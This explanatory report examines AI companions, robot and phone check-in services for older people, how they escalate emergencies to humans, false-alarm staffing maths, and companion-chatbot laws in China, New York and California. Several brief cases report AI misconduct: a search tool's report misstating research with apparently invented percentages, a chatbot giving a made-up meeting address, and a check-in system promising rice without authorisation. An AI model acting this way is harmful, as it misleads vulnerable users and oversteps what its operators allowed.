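The attorneys general cite Horwitz's article for the case. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025) also relies on it, and describes the events with words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly". The case has appeared in many places, but these accounts go back to one investigation. That investigation is unusually strong because it draws on the transcript, the death certificate and Meta's rules. It was part of the work for which Horwitz and a colleague won a prize, according to Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

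### A cancer patient and an admirer of videos

Joe Riley, the man with leukaemia whose death Manoranjan and colleagues mention, was a 75-year-old retired neuroscientist in Seattle who used AI mainly for information. One of his sons described him as in "constant conversation" with AI, about everything from his mortgage to baseball. The Star's *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, tells his story in detail.

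In August 2024 Riley's oncologist advised him to start treatment. At their next meeting, Riley was convinced that his slow-moving cancer had turned into a rare, aggressive form, and that the treatment would make it worse. His blood tests and scans showed no sign of such a change. He later sent the oncologist a report from Perplexity, an AI search engine, as evidence. His son Ben, who writes a newsletter about the limits of AI, found the report in his father's medical records in the summer of 2025. Ben emailed two researchers whose work it cited, and both urged his father to listen to the oncologist. One of them, David Bond, could not recognise the report's summary of his research and thought some of its percentages were invented.

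Riley often read the papers that AI tools cited and tried to check that they agreed with the answers. His oncologist had also warned him that the chance to treat the disease might pass. But he had told his family that treatment was not urgent, so his children could not argue with him until they learned otherwise. By the time he agreed to treatment, he was too frail to take more than a few infusions before asking for a break. He died in December 2025.

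In *The role of AI in the death of my father*, Ben Riley writes, "I don't think AI killed my father." His father feared hospitals, and Ben thinks he might well have found other research to justify avoiding them. This makes the case weaker evidence than Wongbandue's. Wongbandue would not have been invited to New York without Billie, whereas Ben's father had his own reasons to refuse treatment before he consulted Perplexity. A Perplexity spokesperson said the company was "deeply saddened" by his death and committed to improving accuracy.

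Zhang Yulan, an 84-year-old in China's Hubei province, spent ten hours a day watching videos of an AI-generated "bossy president", according to The Star's *China grandma falls in love with AI-generated ‘bossy president’* (2026). She wrote him love letters and lost money on overpriced goods from his online shop before her family found out. The character did not converse with her, so it was not an AI companion. But the videos alone seem to have made her attached enough to buy things, and she might have bought more from a character that answered her letters.

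### Two ElliQ users

Dor Skuler, whose company makes the ElliQ robot, told AARP about a user who kept telling the robot that she felt unwell. The robot asked her permission to inform her chosen contact. She went to an emergency department, where staff treated her for a urinary tract infection that had become sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Skuler is the only source for this case. His account gives no name, date or hospital, and does not explain what the contact did. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) describes ElliQ as able to notify a caregiver when a user feels ill, which makes the story plausible but does not confirm it. Skuler also says the robot does nothing without the user's permission. Sepsis can cause confusion, and a woman who was sicker, or who did not want to bother her daughter, might have said no.

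The evidence is better for a rescue after a fall, though the event was much less serious. For *She was overwhelmed with loneliness after losing her husband of 65 years*, Fry (2023) visited Dottie Elicati, an 84-year-old who lived alone in Pearl River, New York, and had been using an ElliQ for four months. When Elicati fell in her television room, the robot responded when she called out, dialling her neighbour and then her daughter in another state. She was shaken but unharmed.

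The robot got Elicati help from people she knew rather than from an ambulance. ElliQ's maker states on its website that the robot is not an emergency device and tells users to ring 911 in an emergency. Elicati's robot sat in the kitchen, and to use it she had to be conscious, within earshot and speaking clearly enough for it to understand her. She told Fry that she sometimes had to repeat herself even in ordinary conversation. Since she was not hurt, she might also have got up and telephoned the neighbour herself. The case shows that a companion can quickly connect a fallen person to a neighbour, but it does not show that the robot saved Elicati from injury.

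### Check-in calls in South Korea

In late 2024, 77-year-old Chung Yun-hee was vomiting in the bathroom of her flat near Seoul when Naver's check-in service, nicknamed "Talking Buddy", phoned her. She managed a few words and hung up. The system immediately alerted a social worker, and within hours Chung was in surgery for an acute hernia. She told her story to the New York Times, and The Star republished the article as *‘They said AI saved me’* (2026). By her account, doctors said she could have been in serious trouble if she had arrived any later.

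She was also lucky with the timing. If an illness leaves six hours in which help would make a difference, a weekly call, roughly the frequency in the Jeongeup study, has about a 1 in 28 chance of falling within them. A daily call would have a 1 in 4 chance. A robot in the room is always there, but its owner usually has to speak to it first.

Whether the AI saved her also depends on what would have happened without it. A person calling at the same moment would have noticed that she was ill, probably at least as well as the software did. But Naver developed the conversational service because local officials told the company they had too many people to call and too few staff. If nobody else would have called Chung that day, the automated call may be the reason she had surgery in time.

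Social workers described another case to the same newspaper. A woman with mild dementia had wandered off and got lost, and officials located her when she answered her scheduled call. Naver publicised two more cases in 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half*. In Suncheon, a welfare officer noticed signs of illness in what a user said on a call, visited and saved the user, who had cirrhosis, a serious liver disease. In Daegu, similar remarks led to prompt follow-up care. Naver is the only source for both cases, and even by its account, the rescue in Suncheon depended on the officer's decision to visit.

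Human staff also deal with the system's mistakes. It once offered, without authorisation, to send bags of rice to a resident who was short of money. Like Billie's address, the offer was made up, and an older person might have acted on it. Unlike in Billie's case, social workers monitor the Korean calls, so they could notice the promise and correct it.

ICT&health's *When no one calls, AI does* (2026) retells Chung's story and presents it alongside the pooled trials that found no significant reduction in loneliness. A council might still reasonably pay for check-in calls as a safety measure.

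### How often, and compared with what?

According to The Star, Talking Buddy flagged hundreds of emergencies among tens of thousands of users. To judge how well it detects emergencies, a council would also need to know how many it missed and how many alarms were false. The invented figures below are for a service with 30,000 users over one year.

| | Staff received an alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
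| User had an emergency | 300 | 1,200 |
| User had no emergency | 2,000 | 26,500 |

This service could truthfully announce that it had detected 300 emergencies, even though it missed four out of five. Only 13% of the people it flagged were in danger. False alarms also happen in practice. Chung Hae-jin, who supervises the Korean service in Gyeonggi province, said that when older people say they are weak enough to die, they often don't mean it literally, and staff who call back frequently find them cheerful.

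Some of the 300 would have found help without the service. If 200 of them would have rung a neighbour or an ambulance in time, the calls made a difference for the other 100. Individual cases can't show how many people are in that second group, because nobody can observe what each person would have done without a companion.

The cases that reach the public are also a biased sample. Companies have a reason to publicise rescues, and the people rescued are alive to describe them. If a man dies at home two days after telling a robot that he felt tired, his family may never connect the two events. Journalists look for striking harms, and a fatal trip to meet a chatbot is more newsworthy than a user who stops seeing her friends. Some harms may also go unnoticed. Wongbandue's family had a reason to search his messages, but the relatives of a man who lived alone might have known only that he fell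 on his way to the station.

Services could produce much better evidence from records they may already hold. A Korean city could list every user who had an emergency hospital admission and check whether the last call before admission had led to an alert. It could then compare how soon users and similar people without the service reached hospital. To measure harm, a company that keeps its chat logs could count how often its chatbots claimed to be real or suggested meeting when talking to adults.

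## How a companion passes a person to human care

Thongbue Wongbandue told a chatbot that he was confused, but his family read the message only after his fatal fall. When Chung Yun-hee managed just a few words to an automated caller, a social worker received an alert at once. The automated caller was part of a system for escalation, which means passing a person from a companion to a human who can help. Most of the evidence on escalation comes from operating procedures, product documents and laws, which describe what should happen when a user is in trouble but seldom report how often it does happen.

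### Six steps between a fall and a visit

Suppose Mrs Hall slips in her bathroom one evening and breaks her hip while her robot is in the kitchen. Six steps must succeed before anyone helps her.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The robot hears her call out, or detects that she has not answered its morning greeting | She is out of earshot, or the power is off |
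| Threshold | The software classes this as serious enough to report | It treats the missed greeting as a lie-in |
| Consent | She has agreed that the robot may tell someone | She refused last spring, or is too confused to answer now |
| Named recipient | The message goes to Ruth | Ruth has changed her number |
| Timely response | Ruth acts within a set time | Ruth is asleep, two hours away |
| Check | Someone confirms that help has arrived | Ruth rings, gets no answer and assumes her mother is out |

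If each step works 90% of the time and failures are independent, all six steps work only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Making the robot's hearing perfect would raise this to 59%. Adding a neighbour whom the robot alerts if Ruth does not respond would instead raise it to 63%, because the robot would have two chances to reach someone who acts.

The type of signal affects which emergencies a system can detect. Mrs Hall can say what is wrong if she is conscious and within earshot of the companion. If she is unconscious, the only signal is silence, and silence usually has a harmless cause. A change in habits, such as a fortnight of bad sleep, may reveal a slow decline, but that signal would come too late for a stroke.

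### Check-in calls that report to public staff

In Yangcheon, a district of Seoul, an automated system from the telecoms company SK Telecom rings isolated residents once a week to ask about their health, meals, medicines and exercise. It analyses the answers and sends them to staff at the district office and the local community centre. If a resident does not answer, the district calls twice more, at ten-minute intervals, according to an official quoted in the Asia Business Daily. If there is still no response, staff go to the home immediately. If they find no sign of life, they can arrange for the emergency services to break in.

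Under this procedure, the resident does not have to speak, give permission at that moment or have any relatives. The staff who receive the alert can also do more than most relatives could. For one man without family, they arranged surgery, public funding for it and someone to accompany him to hospital.

The procedure is quick once a call goes unanswered, but a man who collapses an hour after his weekly call may lie there for almost seven days before the next one. The three attempts also span only 20 minutes, so a resident who is in the bath or at the doctor's could miss them all and prompt an unnecessary visit. If 5% of the 600 households Yangcheon planned to cover missed all three calls, staff would make 30 visits a week, which a district could probably manage. At the same rate, a city with 30,000 users would need 1,500 visits a week.

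Park reports in *Incheon City Provides Care Services for Elderly Living Alone* that Naver's CareCall sends the results of each call to community centre staff in Incheon, and alerts them if the person does not answer or picks up but says nothing. Staff then decide what to do. Incheon began the service with a pilot of 60 residents, after using the same system for a year to check on about 165,000 people in quarantine during the pandemic.

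The smart speaker programme in rural Pyeongchang allowed a much longer silence before flagging someone. According to *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community*, the system flagged a person after three days without a response, unless they had chosen a different period, and health centre staff followed up on working days. If Mrs Hall answered such a speaker on Wednesday morning and collapsed that afternoon, the system would flag her on Saturday and staff would ring on Monday.

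Participants in Pyeongchang could get help faster by saying "Help me", which connected them to a control centre that a private security company staffed day and night. The centre could send the emergency services. People who could not speak had to rely on the programme's slower route, although they may be in greater danger.

Shortening the three-day wait would bring help sooner but cause more false alarms. When the programme's automated health call failed to reach some participants in the fifth month, the researchers recorded five connection failures, three failed identity checks and one refusal to talk, none of which was an emergency.

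### ElliQ and the user's permission

ElliQ tells a relative about a user's health only if she agrees. ElliQ's website states that, with the user's explicit consent, the robot will update her primary contact about changes such as pain or feeling unwell. Contacts may also hear how she slept, according to Intuition Robotics' *What can I do as an ElliQ contact?*

Berlinger et al., two of whose seven authors work for the robot's maker, describe how the company reached this rule. Its developers discussed whether a relative who had paid for the robot should have a claim on its data, and decided that the user should keep control. The same principle applies to everyday goals. If Ruth suggests that her mother walk more, the robot asks Mrs Hall about the idea and encourages her only if she agrees.

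The rule protects users from being watched without their knowledge, but it relies on their judgement when they are ill, as it did in the sepsis case. The company says it did not design ElliQ for people with severe cognitive impairment.

Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Terms of Use* (2023) states that users cannot reach 911 through the robot and should make sure they have another telephone. The robot needs electricity and Wi-Fi. Its screen stays lit during a power cut, but when the power returns, the robot does not work fully until someone presses a button on its base. A user who sees the lit screen might reasonably assume that the robot can still call her family.

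Doctors receive information more slowly. Broadbent and colleagues report that family doctors and geriatricians have no time to read detailed daily data from dozens of patients' robots. The company therefore worked with a family practice on a weekly report that highlights the most important points and that users can share. The researchers add that doctors need to be paid for the time they spend reading it. A weekly report could show that Mrs Hall has been sleeping badly for a month, but a serious infection can develop and kill between two reports.

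The company has since added what it calls a "check-engine-light" alert, according to Fierce Healthcare, which notifies clinicians when a change in the user's condition makes an assessment advisable. If the alert is usually right, it could save them from searching through routine data, but the company's description includes no error rates.

### General chatbots and smart speakers

ChatGPT can now alert someone the user knows, but only about possible self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name one other adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then aim to review the case in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact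 receives a short message that self-harm came up, with no details of the conversation.

Human review should prevent many false alarms. The delay of up to an hour matters less for someone who has been in despair for weeks than for someone who has just taken an overdose, and ChatGPT also gives users helpline numbers. But an isolated person may have nobody to name as a contact, and the feature alerts only one person. If Mrs Hall names Ruth and Ruth is on a flight, nobody else receives the message. The announcement doesn't describe any check that the contact has acted.

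The feature would not alert Ruth to Mrs Hall's fall, even if Mrs Hall managed to tell ChatGPT that she was on the bathroom floor. ChatGPT might urge her to ring for an ambulance.

Amazon offers a separate service for physical emergencies. Its *Urgent Response FAQs* say that subscribers can reach a trained agent by saying "Alexa, call for help." It is not a 911 service, and it does not work through the speaker when the power or internet is down. The user also has to speak, so it would not detect a person who has lost consciousness.

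The table compares three designs at each step.

| Step | Yangcheon's calls | ElliQ | ChatGPT's trusted contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | No answer, or a worrying answer | User reports pain or feeling unwell | User mentions self-harm |
| Threshold | For silence, three unanswered calls | Software's judgement | Software's judgement, then staff review |
| Consent | Staff receive results automatically | Robot needs the user's permission | User opts in beforehand |
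| Recipient | District and community centre staff | Chosen contact | One chosen adult |
| Response time | Immediate visit after the third call | None set | Company aims to review in under an hour; none set for the contact |
| Check | Visit, with forced entry if necessary | None described | None described |

Of the three systems, only Yangcheon's includes a visit, which requires available public staff. ElliQ and ChatGPT can serve far more people at little extra cost, partly because somebody else has to make any visit.

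### What false alarms mean for staffing

Emergencies are rare, so even an accurate system will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service makes 30,000 calls in a week, and 30 of the people it calls are having a real emergency. The system detects 90% of these emergencies and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other calls:

90% of 30 = 27 true alerts

2% of 29,970 ≈ 600 false alerts

Staff would therefore receive about 626 alerts, of which one in 23 would be real. The table shows how these figures change if the threshold is stricter, or if the service calls people at ten times the risk, such as those who have just left hospital.

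| | Original example | Stricter threshold | Higher-risk users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies | 30 | 30 | 300 |
| Share detected | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| False alarms among other calls | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| True alerts | 27 | 21 | 270 |
| False alerts | 599 | 300 | 594 |
| Emergencies missed | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4% | 7% | 31% |

If staff spend 15 minutes ringing back after each alert, the calls in the original example take 157 hours, or about four full-time workers. Visiting everyone instead, at an hour and a half each, would take more than 23 workers. A sensible compromise is to ring first. If those calls settle nine in ten of the false alarms, staff need to make only about 87 visits, and seven workers could handle both the calls and the visits.

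This is still far less work than making all the calls by hand. At five minutes each, 30,000 calls would occupy more than 62 workers. But because of the false alarms, a council that buys the system would still need some of the people who used to make the calls.

The stricter threshold would avoid about 300 false alarms, or 75 hours of ringing back, but it would miss six more emergencies. Keeping the looser threshold therefore takes about 12 hours of staff time for each extra emergency it finds. Many councils would accept that if the emergencies were strokes, but perhaps not if most were minor. This calculation doesn't include the possibility that staff may respond more slowly once they find that 22 of every 23 alerts are false.

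A check-in service can call on weekday mornings, when staff are at their desks, but someone may ask a robot or chatbot for help at three in the morning. If a prompt response matters, staff have to be on duty all night.

Few measured alert rates are available. In Pyeongchang, the 100 participants activated "Help me" a total of three times over about seven months, and all three were false alarms because the smart speaker had misrecognised a voice command. At that rate, 30,000 users would set off about four false alarms a day, although with only three events the true figure could be from one to 12. The control centre's 24-hour staff could probably handle that number.

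The Pyeongchang system recorded no real emergencies, so its figures don't measure how many it would catch. One participant died during the programme, and 40 of the 100 had fallen in the year before it, so some participants may have been in trouble without saying "Help me".

Genuine needs could create more work than false alarms. The young people who telephoned 120 Meals on Wheels clients in Texas referred 34 concerns in four weeks. If a companion uncovered needs at the same rate among 30,000 users, staff would receive 8,500 referrals a month. The Texas clients were unusually likely to need help, because they already received food deliveries and it was the first summer of the pandemic. But a companion that encourages people to talk about their problems will probably uncover more of them than a short health questionnaire would.

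### China's rules on emergency contacts

China has the broadest legal duty to alert another person. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft for comment (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). The draft would have required minors and older people to register a guardian or emergency contact. If any user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm, the company would have had to have a human take over the conversation and to inform the contact.

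The final text keeps the emergency contacts but drops the requirement for a human to take over. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full measures by the law firm City-Yuwa, sets out the duties. Under Article 12, companies must require all users, not just the youngest and oldest, to provide information such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Under Article 13, a company that finds a user in extreme distress must produce calming messages and encourage them to seek help. If the user clearly shows a life-threatening state, such as attempting suicide, or faces or has suffered a major financial loss, the company must intervene and promptly inform the guardian or emergency contact.

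Older users also lost some protections specific to them. The draft would have required companies to inform an older user's contact of any danger to life, health or property, and to offer psychological help or a route to emergency rescue. It would also have banned services that imitate an older user's relatives. The final Article 15 requires guidance on healthy use, prominent safety warnings and prompt answers to older people's requests for help. Companies must now inform an older user's contact only when a danger meets the higher threshold in Article 13.

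There were reasonable arguments for dropping the human takeover. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called it logistically complicated and cited the scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a crisis could get worse if a stranger suddenly joined a conversation the user thought was private. Large services would also have needed trained staff at all hours. But without the takeover, a company can leave the user talking to software while the company tries to reach a contact who may not answer.

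The requirement to give a contact could also exclude the most isolated people. A woman with no living relatives or close friends may have nobody to name, and a false number would be useless in an emergency. The measures could allow her to name a community worker instead, but they do not require anyone to take that role.

### New York and California

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires less. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), an AI companion must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service such as the 988 helpline, but the company does not have to inform anyone else.

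Another section of the New York State Senate's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* requires companies to tell users, in speech or writing, that they are not communicating with a human. A company must do this when an interaction begins, though it need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue under the law, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

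The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) imposes a similar duty. It bars a companion chatbot from talking with users unless its operator has a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a helpline or text line, and the operator must publish details of the protocol. Unlike in New York, people injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

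SB 243 exempts voice-activated speakers that do not sustain a relationship with the user or tend to provoke an emotional response. An ordinary smart speaker may therefore be exempt, but the law probably covers a robot like ElliQ, which its maker designed to build a relationship.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, which will give the public some of the first alert counts. But the law limits these reports to that number and the company's protocols, so they will not show how many users the service had, how many referrals were false alarms or whether anyone rang the helpline.

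According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the April 2026 version of another California bill, AB 1988, would require a chatbot to warn a user after one credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others. After a second such statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to pause the conversation until a human moderator had reviewed it. An earlier version of the bill set the pause at 20 minutes.

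The pause is meant to interrupt a spiral of dark thoughts and direct the person towards human support. However, the moderator only decides what the company should do and does not have to talk to the user. A lonely man who confides in a companion at night could find that it has stopped answering and that the screen shows only a helpline number. Whether the pause helps may depend on how quickly the moderator acts and whether the man is willing to ring a stranger.

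### Emergencies the laws leave out

The laws of New York and California deal with suicide and self-harm, but older people face many other emergencies. The table shows what each law requires a company to do in five cases.

| What the user tells the companion | China | New York and California |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to end her life | Intervene and inform her contact | Refer her to a crisis service |
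| She has fallen and cannot get up | Probably the same, if her life or health is clearly in extreme danger | No specific duty |
| She is about to send her savings to a fraudster | Intervene and inform her contact | No specific duty |
| Her son hits her | Inform her contact if her life or health is clearly in extreme danger | No specific duty |
| She is outside and does not know the way home | Inform her contact if her life or health is clearly in extreme danger | No specific duty |

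China's measures give suicide and self-harm as examples of a life-threatening state, so the duty can reasonably cover a stroke or a bad fall. The measures also cover large financial losses, which matters for older victims of fraud.

Relying on one emergency contact is risky because that person may be the abuser. Suppose a widower tells his companion that money keeps disappearing from his account, and the person taking it is his son, who is also his emergency contact. An alert about the loss would warn the son and might put the father in more danger. None of the three laws requires a company to offer a different recipient, such as a social worker, when the user complains about the contact.

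Dementia causes problems at nearly every step. A user may not recognise that she is in danger, may forget that she agreed to an alert and may be unable to use a helpline number. New York's notices could remind her that the companion is a machine, but she may have forgotten by the time she needs to know. For adults, California requires a notice only if the chatbot would mislead a "reasonable person". A robot that looks like a lamp might not meet that test, even if a user with dementia believes a woman is speaking to her.

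The laws also do little to cover users who fall silent, because they apply mainly to what users say or write. If Mrs Hall had talked with a companion every morning for a year and then suddenly stopped answering, neither New York's nor California's law would require the companion's maker to act.

### Privacy and the right to refuse help

The simplest way to catch more emergencies is to report more of what users say, but even accurate reports can make users less open. They are likely to be frank only if they can predict who will hear them. Suppose Mrs Hall's robot tells her daughter Ruth that she has been dizzy, and Ruth begins to talk about care homes. Mrs Hall may decide not to mention dizziness again. This would give her more privacy from Ruth but less protection than if the robot had asked her before telling Ruth.

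False alarms also reduce privacy. In the example of 30,000 calls, staff would learn about the health or mood of about 600 people who were in no danger. Many would not mind a friendly call to check, but a man who had joked about dying to a machine he trusted might mind a great deal, especially if the police came with the social worker.

A competent adult may also refuse help that others think she needs. Berlinger et al. distinguish a companion from a surveillance device partly by whether the user permits health monitoring. The distinction is sound, but the user can give permission before a crisis. Waiting for Mrs Hall to consent while she is unconscious would not protect her freedom or her life.

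She could settle most of these questions when the robot arrives. For example, she might agree that if she did not respond all morning, it would alert her neighbour and then Ruth without asking her first. If she said she had fallen, it would ask whether to call for help and treat silence as a yes. It would always ask before telling Ruth that she felt low. If she said that a relative was hurting her or taking her money, it would offer to contact a social worker instead of her family. ElliQ cannot call 911, so she would need another device for that.

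Such a plan would respect Mrs Hall's wishes better than a single box marked "share my data", provided that someone reviews it with her as her health changes. The neighbour has to agree as well. She might be happy to knock on the door once a month but not every time Mrs Hall sleeps late, so the threshold for contacting the neighbour depends partly on how many false alarms she will tolerate.

Messages can also reveal less of what the user said. ChatGPT's alerts leave out the conversation, which protects the user but makes it harder for the contact to judge the urgency. A message could instead give only the fact someone needs to act, such as "she says she has fallen", and leave out what Mrs Hall had been telling the robot about Ruth.
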